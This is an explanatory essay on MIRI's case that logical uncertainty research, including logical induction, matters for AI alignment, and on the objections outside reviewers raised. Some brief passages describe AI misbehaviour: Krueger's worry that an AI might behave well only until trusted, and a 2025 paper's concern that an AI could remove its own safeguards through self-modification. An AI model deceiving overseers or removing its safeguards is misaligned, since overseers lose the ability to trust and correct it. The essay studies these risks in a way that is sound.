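# MIRI's case that research on logical uncertainty matters for AI alignment

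## 2014 and 2015: the first argument, that a reliable AI needs a theory of logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A programmer can read every line of a program and still not know what it will print, and a mathematician can accept the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether a conjecture follows from them. *Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, gives the example of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Mathematics determines whether that digit is odd, but anyone who hasn't computed it will naturally give "odd" a probability of one half.

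The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that does technical research meant to help the arrival of smarter-than-human AI go well. AI alignment is the problem of building advanced AI that reliably does what its makers intend. From 2014, MIRI's researchers argued that a theory of logical uncertainty would make this problem much easier, and that nobody yet had one.

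The case first appeared in a research agenda by Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in June 2015. The first version, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), states the argument rather bluntly. The second, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), keeps the argument but tones down some of the claims. In both, logical uncertainty is one of four topics under "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for work on principled theories of how an advanced AI should reason and decide.

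### A machine in a box

Soares and Fallenstein explain logical uncertainty with the example of a box that has one chute going in and two coming out. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a roundabout contraption of ramps and levers, which takes a ball from the top and drops it into one of the two exits. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can't say where the ball will come out. This is ordinary uncertainty about a fact one hasn't observed, which probability theory handles well. But even someone who knows every part of the machine may be unable to say where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to trace from start to finish. Soares and Fallenstein call such a person logically uncertain.

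Standard probability theory has no room for this state of mind, and it takes only a few lines to see why. Let M be a complete description of the machine and T the statement that the ball leaves by the upper exit. Suppose that M does imply T, although nobody has worked this out. Then "M and not T" is a contradiction, and contradictions have probability 0. Since

P(M) = P(M and T) + P(M and not T),

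P(M and T) must equal P(M), so the probability of T given M is P(M and T) / P(M) = 1. If M implied not-T, the same steps would give 0. A reasoner who obeys the rules and knows the machine must therefore be certain of the correct exit, and a probability of 0.5 or 0.7 counts as a mistake. This assumption, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience.

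The problem also affects reasoning from ordinary evidence. A Bayesian update on an observation requires the probability of that observation given each hypothesis. Bloom and Demski point out that one can't have that probability without knowing what the hypothesis implies.

### From the box to a reliable AI

The argument of the agenda runs roughly as follows.

1. Almost all the reasoning of a smarter-than-human agent will be logically uncertain. It will have to judge where a plan leads, what a piece of software will do, or what an observation implies, without the means to work out the full answer. If that reasoning is unreliable, so is the agent.
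2. Testing can't establish that the reasoning is reliable, because the agent will meet situations, and come up with plans, that its makers never foresaw.
3. Justified confidence therefore takes a formal understanding as well. This means an exact account of the problem the system has to solve, together with an explanation of why this particular system solves it.
4. The explanation must wait until somebody has a system to explain. The account of the problem needn't wait, and researchers can start on it now.

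The claim that nearly all reasoning is logically uncertain is hard to dispute, but it is just as true of people, weather models and chess programs, so it can't by itself show that advanced AI needs a new theory. The argument therefore depends on the agenda's claims about testing and formal understanding.

The main example in the argument about testing is an experiment from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to find a circuit that oscillates. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Restating the case in July 2015, MIRI (2015) argued that the experimenters would have missed this failure if they had tested their designs on a simulated board with every feature they thought relevant, since it wouldn't have occurred to them to simulate radio.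 This is good evidence that tests miss what the tester doesn't think to include. But Bird and Layzell did find out what their circuit was doing, and nobody was harmed. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that a smarter-than-human system might do catastrophic damage the first time it surprised anyone, which Soares and Fallenstein assert.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted the kind of understanding that exists for chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax. He was right, but one of his reasons was bad. He thought no machine could play chess because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed that a machine could in principle find the best move by building a tree of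 every possible move and reply through to the end of the game, then working backwards from the endings. No computer can build the whole tree, and it took 46 years to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. Still, the tree gives programmers a standard for judging rules of thumb. Saying that a rook is worth five pawns, for example, is a guess about the tree, and programmers can ask how good the guess is. Soares and Fallenstein thought that researchers of general intelligence were still in Poe's position, and they wanted a theory of logical uncertainty to provide a similar standard for an AI's everyday guesswork.

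MIRI's restatement gives a second, perhaps better, analogy. People could have got quite far in building neural networks with no formal grasp of probability, but they couldn't have checked, for example, whether a system gave some hypothesis a starting probability of zero and so could never learn it. The restatement compares the question "how would one ideally handle logical uncertainty?" to the one Andrey Kolmogorov had answered about uncertainty over facts. It also explains that MIRI looked for such questions by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the task were far easier, for example if they had enormous computing power.

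Logical uncertainty fits that approach awkwardly, because a reasoner with enough computing power can simulate the Rube Goldberg machine and no longer be uncertain about it. But the problem doesn't go away entirely. Some sentences of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, however long one computes, and an agent can't simulate all of a world that includes itself.

### Four tests for a research topic

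Soares and Fallenstein chose topics by four criteria. A topic had to be tractable, with open problems concrete enough for immediate progress. It had to be uncrowded. They called program verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification) absolutely crucial, but left it out because plenty of people already worked on it. A topic also had to be focused, meaning useful for building aligned systems in particular and not just intelligent ones. Finally, it had to be something people couldn't safely hand over to AI systems.

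That last criterion needs explaining because Soares and Fallenstein fully expected AI to do much of the later research. They were content to leave computer vision to capable machines, because better vision would help almost any agent achieve its own goals. But someone who doesn't understand probability theory and asks a machine to find good ways to revise confidence in a claim can't tell whether it is answering the right question. In the first version, Soares and Fallenstein also considered the obvious objection that people could build a system that reasons well enough, restrict it to areas where they trust it, and have it find the better theory. They replied that in 2014 nobody knew enough to be confident even in that indirect route.

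Logical uncertainty does reasonably well on three of these tests but is doubtful on focus on alignment. MIRI's July 2015 list has only three filters and no longer includes focus.

### What else hung on it

Soares and Fallenstein held that logical uncertainty mattered partly because progress on related problems in the agenda would depend on it.

The standard ideal for an agent's model of the world is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. A predictor sees a string of bits, one at a time, and has to guess the next. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing the string. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. The predictor rules out each program that gets a bit wrong and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. No real computer can carry this out. More importantly, the predictor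 is outside the world it predicts, and it always knows what each hypothesis implies. A real agent is part of its world. Even if it found the exact laws of physics and the exact state of everything, it could not run that hypothesis forward, because the computation would have to include the agent itself running the hypothesis. It would have the right hypothesis but be uncertain about what it implies. That is logical uncertainty, so a realistic agent's model of the world has to deal with it almost by definition.

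The link to decision theory is less direct. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, since neither player can physically affect the other. Defecting then yields 3 rather than 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if it defects. So the program defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. But the two players could never have made different moves, so cooperating would have given each of them 2.

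To see this, the program has to consider what would follow if it gave an output that it mathematically cannot give. Soares and Fallenstein call such a supposition a logical counterfactual, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how to evaluate one. It is also unclear whether an opponent counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or makes the same move only 98% of the time. If we assume that the 98% still holds under the supposition, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 and defecting 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04, but a theory should settle whether it does hold. Logical uncertainty matters here because a reasoner that already knows its own output can derive anything from the supposition that the output is different, while one that doesn't yet know can give both outputs some probability and ask what goes with each. That makes a theory of logical uncertainty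 look necessary for a theory of counterfactuals, which is all that Soares and Fallenstein claimed. It isn't sufficient, since what tends to accompany an action may differ from what would follow from it.

Another case is an agent that builds a successor smarter than itself, or rewrites its own code. The agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a separate paper on Vingean reflection and presented it as one part of keeping an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, in line with human interests.

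People often turn to formal proof when stakes are high, so MIRI began with agents that do the same, and ran into what it called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a parent agent and its successor both act only on what they can prove in some formal system S. To approve the successor, the parent would like to prove in S that whatever S proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if S proves "if S proves X, then X", then S already proves X. If S proved that all its theorems were true, it would prove "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation's system is weaker than the last.

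Soares and Fallenstein argued that these obstacles matter even for a practical AI, which won't run on formal proof, because many of them also appear in early probabilistic logics. They granted that studying successors may seem premature without a general theory of logical uncertainty, but replied that this hard case can show what the theory must be able to do. Vingean reflection was therefore at least as much a test for such a theory as an application of one.

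### The two technical problems

Soares and Fallenstein replaced the box with sentences of arithmetic to make the problem easier to work on. For any Rube Goldberg machine, one can write a sentence that is true if and only if the ball leaves by a particular exit, so a method for assigning probabilities to sentences would also work for the machine. They admitted that it wasn't clear how far this captures the reasoning of a realistic agent.

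MIRI called one of the problems "impossible possibilities". A logically uncertain reasoner must take seriously cases that can't occur, such as a machine doing something it doesn't actually do, and it needs a way to choose which cases to consider. The standard approach from logic is to spread probability over complete and consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence as true or false. But checking consistency takes unlimited deduction. A limited reasoner can instead keep every assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, and drop one when it finds a contradiction. Suppose it starts with two sentences, A and B, and gives each of the four combinations of true and false a probability of 1/4. If it later proves that A implies B, it rules out "A true, B false" and rescales the rest, so the probability of B rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and that of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The open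 problem was how a limited reasoner could do this well in general, and not just avoid the contradictions it happens to have found.

The problem of "logical priors" is how to choose the initial probabilities. The axioms of arithmetic leave infinitely many sentences undecided, so there are many complete theories to spread the probability over, and dividing it equally among them doesn't work. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive starting distribution in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computation can approximate it. Any computable method that comes to believe every true statement of the form "all numbers have such-and-such a property" will end up disbelieving some true statements that are one step more complex. No computable method can therefore have every property one would want, and in 2014 nobody had a settled list of which properties to require instead.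 MIRI's later answer to both problems was logical induction, which it published in 2016.

In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein published a separate report on the topic, "Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty". MIRI announced it in *New report* as the third of six papers supporting the agenda. According to its abstract, it introduces the topic, gives some historical results and poses a set of open problems. The report has little new mathematics, but it ties the argument more closely to self-improvement. An AI weighing a change to its own code has the new program's code but doesn't know how the program will behave, so its most consequential decision is a pure case of logical uncertainty. The report also goes further than the agenda in claiming that, without a theory of logical uncertainty, one can't even ask whether a practical system reasons well under it.

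### Does good reasoning need a theory first?

Taken at face value, that stronger claim is wrong. One could collect ten thousand statements of arithmetic that a system can't settle in one second but a bigger computer can settle in a day, have the system assign each a probability, and then compute the answers. If about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% turn out true, and likewise for its other ratings, it is well calibrated on questions of this kind. This test doesn't require a theory of logical uncertainty. It is a weak test, though, since a system could pass by giving every statement the same probability, equal to the fraction of all the statements that are true. It also reveals little about questions too hard for anyone to check, which are the ones that worried MIRI.

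The broader objection came up when Soares, under the username So8res, presented the July restatement on the discussion forum LessWrong in *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015). Jacob Cannell replied that the demand that theory come first belonged to an older style of computer science. He argued that in machine learning, as in computer graphics, everything is an approximation, and people find out what works by experiment. He suggested testing for safety early, on a population of childlike AIs, and breeding from the safest. Kaj Sotala thought that imagining unlimited computing power could lead researchers to work on the wrong part of the problem, because a system with limited resources would switch between rough models and never have a single true one.

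So8res replied with the example of 1970s expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. So8res argued that their builders might also have said that the world is messy and only special cases will do. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which made a whole class of makeshift solutions obsolete. Cannell disputed this history, saying that graphical models had taken over in a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, but that neural networks were finally replacing expert systems nearly everywhere.

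They also discussed how a future programmer who can build a general AI would explain the way it forms its picture of the world. So8res strongly expected a proper explanation, and suggested that Cannell might expect the programmer to shrug and say it was a big neural net that had trained for a long time. Cannell instead expected the programmer to know in some detail what the circuits were doing. Developers of today's leading systems would have to give an answer much closer to the one about the big neural net. Their networks make useful guesses about what programs will do and which conjectures are true, though no designer first supplied a theory of how to make such guesses.

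An agent can handle logical uncertainty well without its makers having a theory of it, as the human brain had already shown. But the agenda's claim is about what the makers are entitled to believe about the agent, and the success of neural networks is not evidence about that. David Krueger, in the same discussion, gave a reason to side with MIRI against pure experiment: an AI might behave well only until it had won people's trust. Krueger also identified the weak point in the chess analogy. What a network learns is extremely complex, and Krueger doubted that it makes sense to see it only as an approximation to some simple ideal. A rook's value in pawns is a guess about the game tree because a programmer put it there as one. If nobody can say which part of a trained network is the guess, even a perfect account of ideal reasoning can't be applied to it. The agenda calls for both an account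 of the problem and an explanation of the particular system, but it offers to supply only the account.

### Alignment or capability?

A theory of good reasoning should help anyone build a good reasoner, whatever its purpose. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that the topic strikes some people as generic AI research and that a satisfactory theory could shed light on intelligence in general. They argued that it would still make aligned systems "markedly easier" to design, where in the first version they had written "drastically". This defence rests on the idea that people who only want a capable system can build one by trial and error, so a theory saves them some time, but people who want a system they can trust have no substitute for it.

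The asymmetry is plausible, but it depends entirely on the claim that trust requires theory. The precedents don't support it either. Shannon's tree is the basis of programs that play strong chess. In its own restatement, MIRI mentions that the founders of Google DeepMind counted Shane Legg's thesis, a theoretical account of how to solve reinforcement learning problems in principle, among four signs that it was time to start building general AI. MIRI offered this as evidence that theory about what works in principle leads to practice. It does, but here the practice was capability research. Outside reviewers raised related doubts in 2016 and 2017.

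In the first version of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that heuristics for logical uncertainty might yield smarter-than-human systems that work for reasons nobody quite understands, and they thought it unlikely that anyone could align such systems. The revision keeps this warning but doesn't mention logical uncertainty at that point. Neither version claims that general AI is impossible without the theory. For Soares and Fallenstein, the risk that such systems would come first was the reason to hurry. It also means that the theory helps only if it is ready before the systems are and fits the ones people actually build. In a short passage in the first version, they acknowledged that the work might turn out to be irrelevant. They replied that all work done in advance carries this risk, and that the question is whether to start now or to attempt all the theory at the last minute. This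 is a fair answer to someone who would do nothing, but it doesn't address the objection that MIRI's research team, three people in the summer of 2015, should have worked on a different problem.

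## 2016: logical induction, what was proved and what MIRI said it was for

In early 2016 MIRI could solve two parts of the problem of logical uncertainty, but not both at once. Scott Garrabrant, who had joined its research team the year before, led the work on both, and MIRI presented the two results together in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*.

The first paper, "Inductive coherence", deals with logical relations between claims. Suppose a program will print a single whole number. "It prints an odd number" and "it prints an even number" can't both be true, so a good reasoner's probabilities for them should add up to no more than 1, even before it can run the program. Earlier algorithms were sure to get this right eventually, but a reasoner using one could still give both claims 100% until it ran the program. Given a long series of such pairs, an inductively coherent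 reasoner starts to respect the pattern before it can prove the individual cases.

The second paper, "Asymptotic convergence in online learning with unbounded delays", is about basing probabilities on observed frequencies. Someone who can't compute the googolth digit of pi should assign about a 10% probability to its being a 7, because about a tenth of the known digits are 7s. The paper's algorithm uses the results of small computations to predict those of larger ones. Answers can arrive arbitrarily late, so the algorithm scores forecasters only on widely spaced predictions. It converges on the right probabilities, but the bounds on how long that takes are very weak.

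Neither method helped with the other problem. The first derives constraints on probabilities from logic, while the second comes from machine learning and relies on track records. MIRI showed that its two methods were hard to reconcile, but not that no method could solve both problems. Garrabrant then found such a method on a walk to work, according to MIRI's public question session on the Effective Altruism Forum that October (MIRI 2016).

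### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.7 means the reasoner will buy or sell the share at 70 cents. The reasoner posts new prices every day.

Facts enter the market through a "deductive process", which produces a growing list of established sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

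Traders try to profit from the prices. On day n, a trader places orders based on all the prices so far, including that day's. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to compute its strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in what it buys.

Garrabrant and colleagues measure how a trader is doing by considering every way of marking sentences true or false that fits the list so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each of these gives one plausible figure for the trader's net worth in cash and shares. A trader exploits the market if these figures, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices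 that meets this criterion.

A trader can profit without learning which of two sentences is true. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't prove either A or B. The trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" has been proved, the trader's shares must be worth at least $10 together, a gain of at least $5. If the trader could repeat this forever, it would exploit the market. The prices of a logical inductor therefore have to become consistent with the meaning of "or".

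The criterion weakens the standard used in an old argument for the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti and others argued that anyone who breaks those laws will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, known as a Dutch book. But a bookie can also win by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. The new criterion requires safety only from efficient bookies and only from unlimited losses. A reasoner could lose a million dollars to one of these bookies and still be a logical inductor, provided its losses had a limit.

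### Why such a reasoner exists

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm and prove that its prices satisfy this criterion. The result isn't obvious, since there are infinitely many traders to defend against.

1. List every efficient trader. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a time limit. A program that has no valid strategy ready when its time runs out makes no trade that day.
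2. Cap the budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader and scales down its orders so that it can never be more than b dollars down by any plausible figure.
3. Combine the copies into one big "trading firm". The copy of trader number k with budget b gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights the whole firm can't lose more than $2. But if any single trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's business.
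4. Choose prices that leave the firm almost nothing to gain. On day n it can make at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its gains over all time add up to less than $1. The firm therefore can't exploit the market, and neither can any of the traders in it.

In the last step, the firm's orders depend on the prices and the prices depend on its orders. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that there are still prices at which the firm can't profit. It implies that any continuous rule for moving points within a cube leaves at least one point where it was. Here each point is a list of prices between 0 and 1. The rule raises the price of anything the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell, without going above 1 or below 0. At a point that doesn't move, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit from either. The algorithm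 then searches by brute force for a list of fractions close enough to this point.

Orders must vary continuously with price because some sentences refer to their own prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would trade at every price. If the trader's orders were continuous, there would be a price between buying and selling at which it did nothing.

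### Provable claims and digits of pi

Suppose every claim in a sequence is provable, but the proofs get longer and longer, and a reasoner prices each claim at 50 cents until its proof appears. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1, and only then buy a share in another claim. It makes 50 cents each time and never risks more than 50 cents of its own money. It can repeat this forever, so its profit has no limit.

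This can't happen with a logical inductor's prices. Much the same trade works against any price that keeps falling short of $1 by some fixed margin, so the price of the nth claim on day n must rise towards $1, however long the proof takes. The only condition is that an efficient program can write the claims down. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one.

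Suppose the nth claim is that a certain very distant digit of pi is a 7, and that no efficient method can predict these digits. About one claim in ten is true. If the price is 5 cents, a trader who keeps buying gets back 10 cents a share on average. If the price is 15 cents, the trader can make the same profit by selling. The price therefore settles near 10 cents and stays there until the deductive process reaches the digit, when the price goes to $1 or $0.

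So both abilities that MIRI couldn't combine earlier in the year follow from one requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them (a computer can run it, and efficient traders can't exploit it) and proved that ten more follow. This is their main evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning.

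The algorithm can't also come to believe every true statement about all numbers, because of the limit Sawin and Demski had proved. It learns to expect that even an enormously long search for a contradiction in arithmetic will fail, but the probability it assigns to there being no contradiction at all never approaches 1.

### From theorems to alignment

MIRI made fairly modest claims for logical induction. In MIRI's question session, Soares said that it was "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level" and not very useful in isolation. It was one step towards understanding good reasoning, which MIRI expected to be valuable for alignment. Soares also took it as evidence that MIRI's way of working was sound. In 2015 Soares had named five big open problems and hoped for serious progress on any of them within five years. By the time of the question session, Soares counted progress on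 two, maybe three.

In their discussion section, Garrabrant and colleagues offer logical induction as an ideal with which scientists could compare a real system's approximations, much as chess programmers can compare their rules of thumb with Shannon's tree. Their examples include an AI that reasons about computer programs, or about its own beliefs and its effects on the world.

Some of the theorems concern the behavior of programs. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and this can be proved for each input by running the program, but no proof covers all inputs. By day n, a logical inductor will be nearly certain that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take vastly longer. Given an efficient way of generating only programs that halt, or only programs that provably don't, it also learns to expect that behavior. If the programs never halt but this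 can't be proved, it learns not to expect them to halt within any computable time limit.

But all of these results are about infinite sequences of questions, and they allow any finite number of wrong answers. An AI deciding whether to make one particular change to its own code has a single question to answer, and the theorems don't rule out a wrong answer to that question.

A logical inductor also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. If its probability for the nth sentence on day n lies between two bounds, with a little room to spare, it will be nearly certain of that fact. This holds even for paradoxical sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine someone whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner and asks how likely it is that "you will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 tomorrow morning". Becoming more confident in the claim makes it false, and becoming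 less confident makes it true, so the person ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it. A logical inductor's probability for such a sentence likewise settles very close to the threshold.

MIRI cared about a logical inductor's knowledge of its own probabilities because a real agent is part of the world it has to model. In MIRI's question session, one of its researchers reported a preliminary finding that some model agents built on logical inductors learn sane beliefs about their own actions and what those actions do. That goes beyond the theorem, which covers only the inductor's knowledge of its probabilities. People couldn't work out what an AI was trying to achieve from that knowledge alone.

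### Self-trust

The self-trust theorem is the one closest to MIRI's older worries. Very roughly, it states that

P_now(X, given that P_later(X) is above p) ≥ p,

with an error that vanishes over time. A logical inductor may currently think a conjecture unlikely. But on the supposition that it will later give the conjecture more than 95%, its present probability is at least about 95%. In other words, it treats its future opinions as better informed than its present ones.

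The theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one because of paradoxical sentences. Let X be true exactly when its later price is below 50 cents. If the later price is exactly 50 cents, X is false, and a reasoner that deferred to that price would be wrong. The inductor gives X almost no chance on the supposition that the later price is exactly 50 cents, but about 50% on the supposition only that it is extremely close to 50 cents.

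The Löbian obstacle was that a formal system can't generally assert that whatever it proves is true. In MIRI's question session, one researcher pointed out that a similar principle becomes feasible when "assigns high probability to" replaces "proves". This is an advance, but it solves only part of the problem. A parent agent has to approve what its successor will do, whereas the theorem is about what the same inductor will later believe. It doesn't cover a successor with a different design or different goals.

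### The losing chess move

No theorem supported the last of MIRI's hopes. In a note to *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing logical induction, Soares considers an AI that tries to learn what people want by watching what they do. The usual approach is to model the person as an ideal reasoner trying to maximise some reward. If the person makes a losing move in chess when better moves were available, the AI should then conclude that the person wanted to lose, because an ideal reasoner would have known that the move loses.

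A better model would let the person know the rules of chess without knowing everything that follows from them. Logical inductors are an idealised version of such a reasoner, and MIRI suggested that they may help build such a model. The diagnosis seems right, since the absurd conclusion comes directly from assuming logical omniscience. But to learn someone's aims from their mistakes, an AI has to know which mistakes players of that strength tend to make, and the logical induction criterion permits almost any mistakes early on. It allows that the player may have miscalculated, but gives no way to judge how likely that is compared with wanting to lose.

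### What it doesn't solve

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is also impractical but shares its basic idea with many practical methods that combine the predictions of several models. Each day, their algorithm simulates a growing number of traders and then searches for prices by brute force. Users also cannot direct it to a question of interest, such as Goldbach's conjecture, because it has no mechanism for choosing which questions to work on.

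The more basic problem is that the guarantees hold only in the long run, which a faster computer wouldn't fix. In one of the paper's illustrations, the first proof takes a day, the second ten days and the third a hundred. At that rate the tenth takes a billion days, or nearly three million years. By then the patient trader described above has made $5. Cleverer traders could put pressure on the prices sooner, but there is no general way to work out how long the wait will be.

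To prove this, suppose some computable rule gave, for every provable sentence and any chosen distance, a deadline by which the sentence's price would be within that distance of $1. One could then determine whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is still too far from $1 at any deadline. Eventually one would find either a proof or such a price, since the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no method can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so no such rule can exist.

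A guarantee that allows any finite number of surprises does not help if the first one might be a catastrophe, so the alignment argument has a serious gap.

Logical counterfactuals also remained unsolved. In 1993 a mathematician could say sensibly what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Since its proof, strict logic allows any answer, because anything follows from a contradiction. While a proof is still a long way off, a logical inductor has to give some probability to the theorem being false, and its beliefs about that case may well be reasonable, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that they would be. Early conditional probabilities can be nonsense. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, the usual formula makes the probability of A given B 1,200%, which the researchers cap at 100%. An agent has the same difficulty when it asks what would happen if it took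 an action it won't take. MIRI was "cautiously optimistic" that logical inductors would lead to progress here.

### Later work on trust between agents

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to extend trust from beliefs to actions. They ask when an agent that could rewrite itself would see nothing to gain by doing so. They ask this because safeguards in an AI won't last if the AI is motivated to remove them. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 point that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

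Their agents use updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Under most decision theories, an agent that has seen heads would refuse, since paying is now a pure loss. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $45 on average, so an agent that expected to refuse would have had a reason to rewrite itself. An updateless agent has no such reason, because it would already pay.

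Demski and colleagues prove that these agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves, but only under strong assumptions. In the most realistic version, where the agent makes one choice at a time, each modification can change only one other choice. The agent must also expect its separate choices to fit together, and must be able to judge the value of its best later action as well as if it already knew what that action was. They compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it nearly assumes away the difficulty of trusting an agent whose actions you can't predict.

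They argue that removing such assumptions requires a theory of logical uncertainty (they now prefer "computational uncertainty"), and they take logical induction as their starting point. Logical induction fits poorly with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent also has to consider the different states of belief it might reach, but a full description of a logical inductor's future prices is longer than any sentence it currently has a price for.

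In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed getting around the second problem by adding probabilities for these very long sentences, chosen so that each day's price changes follow from updating on the new price list by ordinary probability theory. Demski and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because a reasoner could satisfy the conditions by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a form of updateless decision theory for logical inductors, but not a very good one, and it yielded no theorem about trust.

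Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would make such a theorem possible. Among other things, the agent would need sensible beliefs about what follows from actions it might not take, so the problem of logical counterfactuals remains. Their proposals also don't make the algorithm faster or show how soon its guarantees take effect. They expect the resulting theorem to be more realistic than the present ones but "still woefully unrealistic", and they write that theorems of this kind are far from offering significant practical advice.

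## 2016 and 2017: outside reviewers' objections and MIRI's replies

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to decide how much to give MIRI. Because it had always found MIRI's research hard to judge, it asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months and recruited twelve reviewers. Four were its own technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The eight outsiders were seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

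Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, including logical induction and its two forerunners, the papers on inductive coherence and unbounded delays. MIRI hadn't written up logical induction and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Open Philanthropy's published objections are therefore all to earlier work.

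Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second judgement particularly tentative. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (the training of large neural networks) led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

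MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable. It also pointed out that the two papers had led directly to logical induction, which made MIRI more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction. Before the reviews, Soares gave the paper on inductive coherence a 20% chance of a good response from an outsider, and the paper on delays an 8% chance. These forecasts show that he knew how the work looked to outsiders, but they aren't evidence that the outsiders were wrong.

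Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviews of three finished papers. Soares answered them that September in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

### Will real systems reason by heuristics?

One adviser reviewed a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that reasons about its own proofs. The adviser expected AI systems to be "heuristic reasoners", which use logic where it helps but don't work by proving theorems, and doubted that the paper's puzzles would matter to such systems.

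Soares replied that a heuristic probably won't work very well if it approximates something that wouldn't work. Self-reference can make any reasoner fail, including one that doesn't use formal logic. Suppose a program receives a prediction of its own next action and then does the opposite. The prediction will be wrong whether it came from a theorem prover, a neural network or a person.

Some questions defeat every predictor, but they may be rare, and getting them wrong may do little harm. The reply also assumes that a heuristic approximates some ideal, but a rule found by trial and error may work well even if nobody can say what it approximates. Another adviser thought that problems with self-reference probably don't arise for a reasoner that judges its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares mostly agreed, noting that people more or less manage to trust themselves. He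 wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics, and cited logical induction as progress.

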